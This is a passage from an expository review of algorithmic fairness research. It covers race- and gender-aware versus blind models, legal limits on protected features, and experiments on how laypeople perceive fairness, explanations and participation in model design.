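Removing a feature sometimes harms members of every group. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, used American health survey data to study whom to screen for diabetes. Screening is worth its cost and inconvenience for people whose risk is above 1.5%. A model that left out race and used only age and body mass index estimated the risk for a typical slim 30-year-old Asian patient at 1.15%, when it was really nearly 2%. It estimated the risk for a slim 40-year-old white patient at 1.9%, when it was really 1.3%. Overall, nearly 14% of Asian patients would have missed a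 screening they should have had, and about 9% of white patients would have had one they did not need.

But an aware model does not necessarily equalise error rates. In *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023) compared several models on 4,230 patients who had undergone surgery. The models flagged anyone with at least a 5% risk of recurrence. The cutoff was low because missing a recurrence is dangerous.

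| Patients | False positive rate, blind | False positive rate, aware | False negative rate, blind | False negative rate, aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 69.1% | 64.1% | 3.1% | 7.9% |
| Black | 65.0% | 74.9% | 8.3% | 7.0% |
| Hispanic | 70.0% | 75.7% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 64.4% | 81.9% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| Largest gap between groups, in points | 5.6 | 17.8 | 8.9 | 7.6 |

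The models with and without race were equally accurate overall, each with an AUC of 0.75. Adding race mainly redistributed the errors. The model with race missed fewer recurrences among minority patients and more among white patients, but it would have led to unnecessary tests for more minority patients. Someone who judged the models by unequal false positive rates, ProPublica's main complaint about COMPAS, would choose the one without race, but a patient worried about a missed recurrence might not. The figures for missed recurrences are imprecise. For the Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander group, the fall from 10.0% to 1.6% represents roughly five people.

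### College admissions

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue in *Algorithmic Fairness* that a college seeking a class that is both successful and diverse should not hide race from its predictive model. The college first predicts how well each applicant would do, and then decides whom to admit. In their account, hiding race makes the predictions worse, so a college that wants more Black students should instead change the second step, for example by setting a different cutoff for each group.

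A model that is blind to race can misrank applicants within a single racial group. Suppose a college has decided to admit ten Black applicants and wants the ten most likely to do well. Suppose also that entrance tests predict success well for white applicants, many of whom have had coaching, but that school grades are the better guide for Black applicants. A blind model trained mostly on white students will rely heavily on the test. It will then rank a Black applicant with a high test score and modest grades above one with a modest score and high grades, and the college will admit the one less likely to do well.

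In an example using college admissions data, Kleinberg and colleagues found that including race in the model could give a college both more Black students and a better-performing class. The gain in diversity still depends on the college seeking it. If the college used the race-aware model with one cutoff for everyone, it could admit more or fewer Black students than before, depending on which applicants the race-blind model had underrated.

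In an expanded version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) reach a similar conclusion about fairness rules more generally. They prove that several popular rules would usually leave a college with a class both less diverse and less well prepared than it could have admitted by pursuing diversity and preparation directly.

Removing race can also make individual results less stable. *Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support* (2024) repeatedly retrained a ranking model on random resamples of the same data. Under every policy, at most 9% of applicants were consistently in the top 20%. Removing race made the rankings more arbitrary for most applicants. An applicant might reasonably see this as a fault in the process, but a survey question about whether race is fair to use would not reveal it.

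American colleges can no longer adopt the policy that Kleinberg and colleagues recommend. In 2023, the Supreme Court barred them from explicitly considering race in admissions, although they may consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected their life.

### Leaving the feature out anyway

Coots and colleagues explain that American law prohibits two kinds of discrimination in lending. Disparate treatment means basing a decision on a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking practice that affects groups unequally without adequate justification. A model that is blind to the characteristic avoids disparate treatment but can still have a disparate impact, and the simplest way to correct its errors is to add the characteristic, which the law forbids. Criminal courts have sometimes been more flexible. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme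 Court accepted a risk tool that took gender into account because doing so made the scores more accurate. But the defendant had objected on due process grounds, and the court did not decide whether such a tool violates the constitutional right to equal protection.

One moral argument for excluding a feature such as gender is that it is wrong to treat people differently because of a group they did not choose to join. If a man and a woman have identical records, a model that uses gender gives the man a higher score because of what other men have done. People who hold this view can accept that a model without gender makes more mistakes and still think that a court has no right to use gender to avoid them.

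Including race in a medical formula may also lead doctors and patients to think that health differences between races are biological, even when the real causes are poverty or poor access to care. A common example is the standard formula for kidney function. According to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, it raised Black patients' results by about 16% on the conjecture that they had more muscle. This made their kidneys look healthier than they were, and delayed diagnoses and access to transplants. However, Khor and colleagues cite studies in which a formula without race underestimated kidney function more for Black patients than for white ones.

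The second worked example gives another argument for banning protected attributes. Anyone who wants to include such an attribute has to show that it corrects a distortion rather than carrying one, and this often depends on facts nobody has recorded. A ban is crude, but an inspector can check compliance by reading the list of features.

Opponents of exclusion reply that people with the same record can differ in risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel would treat people alike if they are equally likely to reoffend, and a blind model fails to do that whenever the same facts predict different risks in different groups. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues consider both positions defensible, but they ask supporters of blind models to acknowledge the harm these models can do, such as overlooking some Asian patients' risk of diabetes. Such harm is hardest to justify when it falls on the people the exclusion was meant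 to protect.

Opponents also object that a blind model is harder to check. *Race-Aware Algorithms*, an article in the *California Law Review*, warns that discarding demographic information makes bias harder to detect. Rambachan, Kleinberg and Mullainathan would require private companies to disclose their algorithms but would not restrict how the companies train them. Answering this objection does not require an aware model, because an auditor can use race or sex to measure the errors without giving the model either, as Coots and colleagues did with estimates based on names.

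Sometimes the distorted input can be corrected instead. Suppose the county in the first example replaced arrests with a count of offences reported by victims, and this count did not depend on how heavily police patrolled an area. People in the lower-risk half of each group might then have no offences on record, and people in the higher-risk half might have two. A model with this one feature would be 70% accurate, with a false positive rate of 33% in both groups, without using group membership. For lending, Coots and colleagues say it is unclear which additional facts would have this effect, or whether a lender could collect them.

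## What people's sense of fairness responds to

The argument for letting a model use race or sex is based on its results, such as fewer women in jail at the same level of public safety. Laypeople usually object to these features before they have seen any results. They may be judging the inputs themselves, or guessing how using them will affect people. To find out which, some researchers have varied what they tell people about a model while keeping its decisions the same. Others have shown people the decisions without the inputs.

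### What people expect race to do

Nyarko, Goel and Sommers (2021), in *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, surveyed a sample of 1,009 people that matched the American population in age, sex and ethnicity, as well as 209 computer scientists and 249 lawyers. Respondents chose between two tools for deciding which defendants to release before trial. For half of the respondents, the tools differed in whether they took account of race, and for the other half, in whether they took account of gender.

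Among members of the public who got no further information, 90% preferred the race-blind tool (76% strongly), and 65% preferred the gender-blind one. This group had only 126 people, so each figure is based on about 60 answers.

Another 120 people first read a short passage in which an expert argued against blindness. In the version about race, the expert argued that a blind tool overestimates the risk of Black defendants, because police often arrest Black men for minor violations but let white men go. In the version about gender, the expert made a similar argument based on women's lower rate of violent crime.

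The researchers scored preferences from −3 (strongly prefer the blind tool) to 3 (strongly prefer the other). The figures for race imply an average of about −2.2 among people who had not read the passage. The average was close to zero for both race and gender among those who had. Computer scientists and lawyers responded in much the same way.

Another 613 people saw numbers instead of an argument. The blind tool always released 50 of every 100 defendants in each group. The tool that used race released between 30 and 70 of every 100 Black defendants, depending on the version, and the more Black defendants it released, the fewer white defendants it released. Support for it rose with the number of Black defendants released. But even the version that released 70 got less support than the tool had received when people read the expert's argument. The researchers suspect that people found the examples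 in the argument easier to relate to. Another possible reason is that the argument described correcting a mistake, whereas releasing 70% of one group and 30% of the other may look like favouritism.

People who got no information answered almost exactly like those who had learned that the tool would release fewer Black defendants. Evidently most people assume that a model with access to race will use it against Black defendants. But when asked to choose between two reasons for preferring a blind tool, only 25% of those without information chose the harm to Black defendants or women. The rest chose the principle that a court should treat people as individuals. Even people who chose the principle were more favourable to using race if they had read the passage, though the difference was smaller for them.

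The passage was one-sided and ended by stating that the blind tool discriminates. Some respondents may have deferred to the experts, and a rebuttal might have persuaded many of them to change back. Still, many people seem to object to race as an input because of the results they expect, and those expectations can change. In the 2016 survey by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, the promise of accuracy likewise doubled the share who thought it fair to use race, from 21% to 42%.

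### Changing the explanation but not the model

Most people see only an explanation of a model, not its rules. The explanation may list the features that mattered or approximate the model with simpler rules. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested how far such an explanation can mislead people. They first asked 47 law students which of 37 features a bail model should and should not use. The students most wanted to exclude race and gender, and most wanted to include previous jail terms and missed court dates.

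The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender but ignoring jail terms and missed court dates. It was 83% accurate on held-out cases. They also wrote three explanations of the model, each a set of simple rules that reproduced at least 97% of its decisions. They showed 41 of the students either the model's actual rules or one of the explanations, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

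| What the students saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | Shown | Absent | 9.1% |
| Explanation | Shown | Shown | 10% |
| Explanation | Absent | Absent | 70% |
| Explanation | Absent | Shown | 88% |

With about ten students per row, the difference between 70% and 88% could easily be due to chance, but the difference between 10% and 70% is too large to dismiss. The students' written reasons also mostly concerned race and gender. The students knew more about bail than most laypeople do, and they had read a warning that the explanations showed only correlations.

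The explanation that received 88% approval didn't use race or gender, but its rules reproduced 98.2% of the model's decisions because other features contained nearly the same information. If a court had used those rules instead of the model, fewer than 2% of decisions would have changed.

A developer can therefore win approval for nearly the same decisions by describing the model differently or by replacing race with its proxies. The process fairness score from the 2018 study would rise after the replacement if people found it more acceptable to use the proxies than to use race, even if the new model flagged the same people and so made the same errors.

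More access to the model may help people judge it. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other students ask for different explanations of the model, including how it treated defendants of each race, and only one trusted it.

### Distrust that moves errors around

Accurate explanations can mislead too. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022), 600 laypeople read 14 short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher. Everyone got the same recommendations from a computer. A third of participants saw no explanation, a third saw highlighted words related to the job, such as "research" and "students", and a third saw highlighted words associated with gender, such as "husband" or "she". Both sets of highlights were accurate, because the researchers had trained two models on separate vocabularies and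 picked biographies on which the models agreed.

The recommendations were wrong for six of the 14 people, and every error matched a gender stereotype. They labelled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

In Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, participants rated the computer's procedure as less fair when the explanation showed gendered words rather than job-related ones, and they overrode it 4.5 percentage points more often. The extra overrides were no better targeted at the computer's mistakes, and neither explanation made participants' final answers more accurate than having none.

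The gaps in error rates between men and women nonetheless narrowed when participants saw gendered words and widened when they saw job-related ones. An invented example shows how the gaps can narrow with no gain in accuracy. Suppose a computer labels eight of 14 people correctly, and a participant who suspects bias changes two of the women's labels from teacher to professor, one rightly and one wrongly. The participant also gets eight right. But the number of women professors mislabelled falls from three of four to two of four. No men professors are mislabelled, so the gap among professors shrinks from 75 percentage points to 50. Among teachers, three of four men are mislabelled, and the number of women mislabelled rises from none to one of three, so the gap shrinks from 75 points to 42.

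Distrust of gendered words helped here because the recommendations followed stereotypes. If a model used sex to correct an overestimate of women's risk, the same distrust could lead a judge to undo the correction. Schoeffer and colleagues found that low fairness ratings were associated with more overrides, but not with an ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones.

### Irrelevant detail and visible bias

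Even information that has no bearing on fairness can raise people's ratings. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a crude model that predicted that Black men would fail the American bar exam and that everyone else would pass. It was 93.7% accurate, but predicting that everyone would pass would have been 94.8% accurate.

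The researchers showed 83 people eight of the model's predictions. The 28 people in the basic group saw the candidate's profile and learned that computer scientists at a prestigious university had built the model. Another 27 also saw accuracy statistics. The remaining 28 saw the statistics, charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates. All of this information was correct, but none of it revealed that the model used only race and gender.

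On a scale from 1 to 7, the basic group rated the model's fairness across race at 3.9 on average, compared with 4.8 in each of the other groups. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics differed in the same direction, but not significantly. People who saw everything also agreed with 83% of the model's predictions, compared with about 70% in the other groups. In the basic group, 12 of 28 people noticed a problem with race or gender. Nobody in any group worked out exactly what the model was doing.

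The form of an explanation also affects people's sense of fairness. *Explaining Models* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) compared four kinds of explanation in an experiment with more than 160 Mechanical Turk workers and found that people considered some kinds inherently less fair. Different kinds also exposed different problems, such as bias throughout the model or unequal treatment in a single case.

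An interface could instead show people the model's bias. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) had 48 non-experts make parole decisions on their own, with a computer's recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the model's supposed ethnic bias. Participants' decisions showed less ethnic and sex bias with the charts than when they decided alone.

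Most of the improvement may have come from the recommendations, which the researchers had balanced between groups. Adding the chart made decisions only slightly fairer. The chart's figures were randomly generated, so participants could not have been learning about a real model. They may have become more careful once they saw bias mentioned on the screen.

### Which results look discriminatory

When people see only a model's results, they have to decide which numbers to compare. In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) tested which statistical measure of fairness best matches people's choices. Each test showed ten imaginary people, identified by race and sex, with their true outcomes and the predictions of two equally accurate algorithms. Participants chose the algorithm they considered more discriminatory and explained why.

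An invented test with five men and five women shows how the choice can reveal a measure. Three of the men and one of the women reoffend, and each algorithm gets eight of the ten people right:

| | Men flagged | Women flagged | Reoffending men missed | Reoffending women missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm A | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
| Algorithm B | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 1 |

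Someone who cares about demographic parity will call B discriminatory because it flags men twice as often, while someone who cares about equal false negative rates will call A discriminatory because it misses only men.

The study had 100 Mechanical Turk workers judge predictions of crime and another 100 judge predictions of skin cancer. After each answer, a program picked the test that would best separate the fairness measures that could still explain the person's choices, so 20 tests per person were enough. Demographic parity matched the choices of 80% of the crime group and 73% of the skin cancer group. No other measure matched more than 4% of either group, and the program could not confidently classify the rest.

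The researchers had expected people to care about false positives and false negatives in the crime scenario and about equal accuracy in the cancer scenario. They tried again with 20 people per scenario and a menu that calculated the measures for the participants. Demographic parity still matched the responses of 17 of the 20 people in the crime scenario, but only nine of the 20 in the cancer scenario.

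These results are strong evidence about how people judge such displays, but much weaker evidence about what they want from a real model. Participants knew only the race, sex and outcome of each of the ten people. Because they saw no criminal records or symptoms, they had little reason to accept that an algorithm should flag one group more often. One participant asked for age and education. Participants may also have compared flags because counting them is easier than calculating error rates.

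The main experiment also left out equal false positive rates, the measure at the centre of the COMPAS dispute. The researchers included it only in a version of the experiment without demographic parity, where most participants did not clearly fit any measure. In the study by Luo and colleagues, none of the 18 participants ranked ordinary demographic parity first.

People may also give up some equality for accuracy. In a separate survey, Srivastava and colleagues offered people three algorithms. The most accurate was right for 89% of women and 99% of men, and the most equal was right for 86% of each. More people put accuracy first when the algorithm was for skin cancer than for flu, and when it affected jail time than bail. The most equal algorithm was less accurate for women as well as men, so someone who rejects it may still care about the disadvantaged group.

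Galen Harrison and colleagues (2020) asked people to choose between imperfect bail models. As Nyarko and colleagues describe the study, respondents generally preferred a model that ignored race, even if it led to unequal accuracy or unequal chances of bail. They were split when the alternative used race to equalise false positive rates. They also marginally preferred equal false positive rates to equal accuracy. Perhaps people more easily see injustice in wrongly labelling someone dangerous than in a difference in overall accuracy, which mixes that error with wrongly releasing someone.

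### Equal treatment and favouring the disadvantaged

Equal treatment has much wider support than any particular error measure. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, ran two experiments with 1,193 Americans, 598 of whom read about hiring and 595 about bail. Each participant read about one of four algorithms:

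- A "fair" algorithm was equally likely to recommend similar people from any group.
- An "affirmative" algorithm favoured groups that had historically faced discrimination.
- A "discriminatory" algorithm favoured historically privileged groups.
- A comparison algorithm came with no information about how it treated groups.

Participants did not see these labels. They rated the algorithm's fairness and objectivity, and how far they trusted and supported it.

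Participants rated the fair algorithm higher than the affirmative and discriminatory ones on every question, and their political views made no difference to how they rated it. They were divided over the affirmative algorithm. In hiring, they rated it higher on average than the discriminatory one, and the more liberal they were, the more they trusted and supported it. In bail decisions, they rated it no better on average than the discriminatory one; white participants rated it lower than other participants did, and political views had no significant effect.

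The researchers trace some of this disagreement to beliefs about who is disadvantaged. The descriptions didn't name any groups, so participants had to think of their own. Liberals were more likely to name racial minorities, women, and gay and transgender people. In the bail experiment, white participants were less likely than others to name racial minorities. So two people can agree that an algorithm should help disadvantaged groups but disagree about whether a particular one does.

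Some participants first read two paragraphs about past and continuing discrimination in hiring or bail, but this did not significantly affect their ratings. A passage of similar length had a large effect in the study by Nyarko and colleagues, but it made a different argument. Nyarko's respondents learned how ignoring race could make a tool misjudge a defendant, so they could see using race as a way to make the tool more accurate. Lima's participants learned that society had wronged some groups, which does not show that favouring those groups would make the predictions more accurate. People may be more willing to accept unequal treatment as the correction of an error than as compensation, although nobody has compared the two passages in one experiment.

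The agreement on the fair algorithm also doesn't settle whether that algorithm treats groups fairly, because an algorithm that treats similar records alike can still wrongly flag members of a more heavily policed group more often.

### When unequal accuracy seems legitimate

People's explanation for a gap can affect whether they object to it. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people about a cancer detection system for two groups, Race A and Race B. In one of the 28 questions, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate and a model trained only on Race B was 78% accurate. Race A had three times as much training data. Respondents then rated the fairness of three possible final systems:

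| System | Accuracy for Race A | Accuracy for Race B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal at the higher level | 88% | 88% |
| Equal at the average | 83% | 83% |
| Unequal | 88% | 78% |

When the separate models were equally accurate, respondents preferred a final system that was equally accurate. When the separate models' accuracy differed by ten points, the unequal system got the highest average rating. It was rated significantly higher than the system set at the average accuracy, but its lead over the system set at the higher accuracy was less certain.

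Ratings also depended on which group had less data. When the group with less data also had lower accuracy, ratings of the three systems did not differ significantly. When that group had higher accuracy, respondents more clearly favoured the unequal system. They apparently reasoned that a shortage of data could not explain the gap, so cancer must be harder to detect in the other group.

That reasoning makes sense when the alternative to the unequal system is one set at the average, which lowers accuracy for one group to raise it for the other. It does not explain why anyone would rate the unequal system above one that is 88% accurate for both groups, which would raise accuracy for Race B without lowering it for Race A. Tong and colleagues suggest that respondents treated the separate models' accuracy as a reference point and judged departures from it as less fair. Respondents may also have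 doubted that 88% was achievable for Race B.

These respondents were not a cross-section of the public, because the researchers recruited mainly through the mailing lists of an electrical engineering and computer science department, graduate dormitories and data science groups on LinkedIn. Fifty-two of the 85 rated their knowledge of machine learning at 5 or higher out of 7. A layperson who doesn't know that models need data might not excuse a gap, or might excuse it for other reasons. Of the 380 people who started the survey, 186 did not finish, and the researchers excluded others for rushing, inconsistency or giving nearly identical ratings. Such ratings can come from inattention, but also from seeing no moral difference between the systems.

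### When people and the statistic disagree

If people call a model fair when its false positive rates differ widely between groups, they may have overlooked something, or false positive rates may be the wrong test. Tong and colleagues favour the second explanation for their own results, arguing that measures requiring equal error rates ignore legitimate differences between groups and that imposing them could reduce public trust in a system. Srivastava and colleagues go further and hold that the right measure for a given decision is the one that reflects people's idea of fairness. Specialists also question statistical measures of fairness. In a talk abstract posted under the title *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, Sharad Goel argues that requiring a model to satisfy popular mathematical definitions of fairness will not generally solve the problem of biased data.

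People's approval of a model can be evidence against a fairness statistic, but only if they have seen and understood the model's results. Someone had to decide that equal false positive rates matter more than calibration, and the public may reasonably decide otherwise. The students in Lakkaraju and Bastani's study trusted the disguised model, but nobody had shown them its errors by group. They were therefore not approving of unequal errors, and their trust is not evidence against any statistic.

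An experiment could separate the two explanations by showing people the error rates for each group, checking that they understand them, and asking for a second rating. If ratings fall, people lacked information when they gave the first ones. If ratings stay the same and people can give a reason, such as a real difference in risk, the statistic may be measuring something they do not consider unfair. The result would be more convincing if people also heard the best argument on each side, which Nyarko's respondents did not.

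Researchers can also change something clearly irrelevant, such as the number of charts on the screen. Ratings rose with more charts in the study by Correll and colleagues, and that kind of rise is a poor reason to abandon a measure. Another check is to swap the groups, as Tong and colleagues did with Race A and Race B. When both groups had the same amount of data, the ratings followed the same pattern whichever group was ahead. Real groups would be a harder test, because respondents might excuse a gap that hurts one group and condemn the same gap when it hurts another.

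Some disagreements depend on facts that researchers can check. Suppose people accept lower accuracy for Race B because they believe cancer is harder to detect in that group. A hospital could test this by collecting more records from Race B and retraining the model. If accuracy rises to match Race A's, the respondents were excusing a gap caused by a shortage of data. If it stays ten points lower despite ample data and better tests, their case against requiring equal accuracy becomes much stronger.

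## Whether a say over the features makes decisions more acceptable

Most respondents in the studies above judged models that other people had built. Letting laypeople choose features would give some of the people affected by a model a part in building it. Research on courts and workplaces suggests that having a say could make decisions more acceptable even when it doesn't change them. If so, a bank that lets customers vote on features might face less resentment from rejected applicants even if the vote changed few decisions.

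### The voice effect

In the 1970s, the psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker studied how people want disputes to be settled. They distinguished control over the process, such as the chance to present one's own evidence, from control over the decision. Their work led to the finding, now known as the voice effect, that people accept an unfavourable result more readily if they have had a say beforehand.

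Suppose a bank's customers rate its fairness from 1 to 7. When they have no vote on the model's features, successful applicants give the bank 5.5 on average and rejected applicants give it 3.5. When they have a vote, the averages are 5.6 and 4.5. The one-point rise among rejected applicants is the voice effect.

Thibaut and Walker thought that people value a say because they expect it to improve their result. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler later argued that people also see how an authority treats them as a sign of their standing in the group. *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022) reviews this research, which has found that people who consider procedures fair are more likely to see an authority as legitimate and to obey the law.

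One vote on features among 10,000 gives a customer almost no influence over the model, so it should do little for people who want a better result. It could still satisfy people who want recognition, if they believe the bank is listening.

A say over features is also only part of what people expect from a fair procedure. *Perceptions of algorithmic criteria* (2024), a paper published by Brookings, lists six requirements from the psychologist Gerald Leventhal: consistency, accuracy, ethicality, representativeness, suppression of bias, and correctability. A vote on features mainly addresses representativeness. It doesn't give an applicant a way to correct a decision the bank based on a wrongly recorded income.

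Studies that give people a say in building a model often fail to separate three reasons a person might accept it. A customer may approve of a loan model because she chose its features herself, because other customers chose them, or because she likes the features. To separate these reasons, a bank could let one group of customers help choose the features, then use the same features for everyone, telling some of the remaining customers that analysts chose them and others that fellow customers did. Surveys that ask whether a feature is fair to use measure only how much people like the features.

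### Control over inputs and over predictions

The best evidence on choosing features oneself comes from research on algorithm aversion, people's reluctance to use an algorithm even when it forecasts better than they do. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) ran three studies in which people earned money for accurate forecasts and could use either their own forecasts or an imperfect algorithm's. People were much more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they forecast better as a result. The size of the change allowed made little difference, so people apparently wanted some control rather than as much as possible.

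Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in a paper also called *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, compared this kind of control, known as outcome control, with process control. They repeated an earlier experiment on outcome control and added conditions in which participants could choose the model's inputs or its learning algorithm. They recruited participants on Mechanical Turk and Prolific.

| What participants could control | Effect on algorithm aversion |
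|---|---|
| The use of the model's predictions | Reduced it, but the replication only partly confirmed the earlier findings |
| The training algorithm | Reduced it |
| The inputs | Did not reduce it |
| Both the process and the predictions | Reduced it no more than one kind of control alone |

The result for inputs counts directly against the idea that people accept a model more readily if they chose its features. It is unclear why choosing the algorithm worked when changing the inputs did not. Choosing an algorithm may feel like choosing an adviser, whereas changing the inputs may draw attention to the model's flaws. The result for algorithms fits earlier research on business forecasting. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reports that people who can choose the forecasting model are sometimes more satisfied and make fewer changes to its forecasts.

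The results of a smaller experiment are more compatible with an effect of having a say over the inputs. Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (2021), in *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, had 157 students at a German university forecast a share price over ten rounds. The price depended on four known factors and chance. Before starting, the students chose whether to be paid for the accuracy of their own forecasts or a computer's.

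| What students could change if they chose the computer | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 44% |
| Each forecast, by up to €5 | 69% |
| The weight of one input, market sentiment, once | 58% |

Only the 25-point rise from control over forecasts was statistically significant. With about 50 students per group, the true effect of control over the input could be anything from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 33. The gap between the two kinds of control could be due to chance, so the experiment does not establish that changing forecasts works better than changing inputs. The researchers had told the students that sentiment was the weakest of the four factors, so control over a more important input might have persuaded more of them.

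Giving students this control did not make the computer less accurate. Its average error was €13.30 when students set the weight of sentiment and €13.40 when they could change nothing. Students who relied on their own forecasts had an average error of €18.28 and earned about a euro less.

Publishing the list of features may increase acceptance less than letting people change the predictions. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) repeated the work of Dietvorst and colleagues and added a model whose workings participants could see. Its results suggest that a tangible sense of control matters more than seeing how the model works.

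People who can change a model's predictions may not change them much. In the Knowledge at Wharton interview *Wharton's Cade Massey and Joseph Simmons discuss how to overcome 'algorithm aversion'*, the two researchers describe schools that received a model's recommendations and could change them freely. Staff were sceptical at first but eventually used the recommendations almost unaltered. This is an anecdote, but it concerns real decisions over a longer period than any of the experiments.

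In all these cases, the people with control were using a model to help them forecast or decide, so they resemble the judge in the bail example more than the defendant. A defendant can't choose whether the court uses the model, and may care more than a forecaster about whether a feature is morally acceptable.

Gubaydullina and colleagues suggest that future research could test giving users only the illusion of control, which might reduce aversion without making forecasts worse. This would be a minor deception for a student forecasting share prices. But if a court held a public vote on features and ignored the result, people would accept its decisions in the mistaken belief that they had influenced them.

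### Building a model of one's own priorities

In *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019), participants designed a system that would affect their own work. The researchers worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers take surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries. Staff matched donations with recipients by hand, often according to convenience, and 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. An algorithm would have to weigh the recipients' need against the distance volunteers had to drive.

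The researchers recruited 23 staff members, volunteers, donors and employees of recipient organisations. Participants proposed features in earlier interviews, and the researchers kept those that were mentioned most often and had reliable data. These included travel time, the poverty rate in the area and the time since the organisation's last donation. The researchers left out addresses and types of organisation because these might hint at the clients' race, sex or age and bias the answers.

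Each participant then built a personal model:

1. The participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two invented organisations should get a donation, and a computer learned from the answers how much weight the person gave each feature.
2. Participants who continued also wrote their own scoring rules, giving points for each feature.
3. They compared the two models and chose the one that better represented their beliefs.

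Writing rules made some people reconsider a feature. One volunteer noticed that she had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided that size should not count.

Ten of the 15 people who finished chose the model the computer had learned. For the 14 with complete data, the learned models predicted an average of 83% of their answers to 50 new questions, compared with 78% for the scoring rules. One director of a shelter and food pantry chose his own rules, even though they matched 76% of his answers and the learned model matched 90%, because he thought policy should follow from principles rather than from case-by-case choices.

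For each donation, every personal model ranks all the possible recipients. The system combines these rankings using the Borda rule. With 100 organisations, the top one in each ranking gets 99 points, the next 98 and the last none, and the organisation with the highest total comes first. According to *WeBuildAI*, all but one of the participants thought that influence should depend on a person's role. On average, they gave the charity's staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Three staff members took part, so each had about 15% of the votes. The system shows the 12 highest-ranked organisations to an employee, who makes the final choice.

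When tested on records of past donations, the combined model sent more food to needier organisations than the human dispatchers had, without making the journeys less efficient. In interviews, participants said they trusted the model and considered it fair, and they expressed more sympathy for the charity.

The comparison with past donations is good evidence that people without technical training can help to design a workable system, although the people who eat the food had no direct say in it. The interviews are much weaker evidence of a voice effect, because everyone who judged the model had helped to build it. Participants may have liked the result because they had chosen it, because colleagues had, or because it helped poorer areas. They were also volunteers who had spent hours with the researchers, and they saw the recommendations in a demonstration rather than after losing a real donation.

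### Choosing for others and being chosen

A panel that selects features usually makes rules for other people, who may see things differently. Estornell, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Features Used by Algorithms on Perceptions of Fairness*, tested this with 114 "selectors" and 1,404 "workers", all from Mechanical Turk. The selectors recommended an algorithm for hiring people to label photographs of dogs by breed. Each compared two of these three:

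| Algorithm | Facts it used | Accuracy, version with small differences | Accuracy, version with large differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Performance on a labelling test | 88.4% | 73.0% |
| 2 | The same, plus eyesight and age | 91.6% | 81.9% |
| 3 | The same, plus parents' occupation and income | 94.7% | 94.7% |

The researchers invented the algorithms and the figures, and told participants so afterwards. They chose the features with the help of a pilot survey of 50 people, who considered eyesight and age relevant to the task but beyond a person's control, and parents' occupation and income neither relevant nor controllable. In the pilot, fairness ratings rose by about 0.9 points for each point of relevance, but did not depend on whether people could control the feature. In the 2018 survey on bail, whether people could control a feature had at least a small effect.

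Selectors preferred the more accurate algorithm in each comparison. They also judged Algorithm 3 fairer than the other two, although it used parents' income to decide who could label dogs. Instructions that stressed fairness did not significantly change their choices. Selectors apparently took higher accuracy as proof that a feature was relevant.

The workers took the labelling test, supplied the other facts that their algorithm supposedly used, and were told whether it had hired them, though the decision was actually random. They then rated how fair the procedure was, whether the decision was justified and how satisfied they were. Each worker also got a $1 bonus and could share it with the selector who had supposedly chosen the algorithm. The researchers used this sharing to measure goodwill because it cost the worker money.

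Workers who had been hired gave higher ratings and hardly cared which algorithm had hired them. The rejected workers' reactions depended on what they knew:

- When they saw the accuracy figures, they considered the decision more justified and were more satisfied if the algorithm had used facts beyond their control. Their fairness ratings did not differ significantly.
- When they did not see the figures, their ratings of the three algorithms were similar, but fewer of them shared the bonus if the algorithm had used their parents' occupation and income.

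Workers' decisions about sharing the bonus therefore showed a dislike that did not appear in their ratings. Rejected workers seem to have wanted a justification for the use of their parents' income, and high accuracy was a partial one. Yet when the differences in accuracy were large, more of them shared the bonus under Algorithm 2 than under the more accurate Algorithm 3.

People's own circumstances also mattered, but only for eyesight. Workers with poor eyesight gave ratings about one point lower on a five-point scale than other workers did, a larger gap than the one between hired and rejected workers. Ratings differed little by age or by whether workers' parents had low incomes. Someone with poor eyesight can easily tell how that feature might count against them, but the possible harm from using parents' income is much less obvious. These workers may also have disliked a task that required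 them to examine photographs, whichever features the algorithm used.

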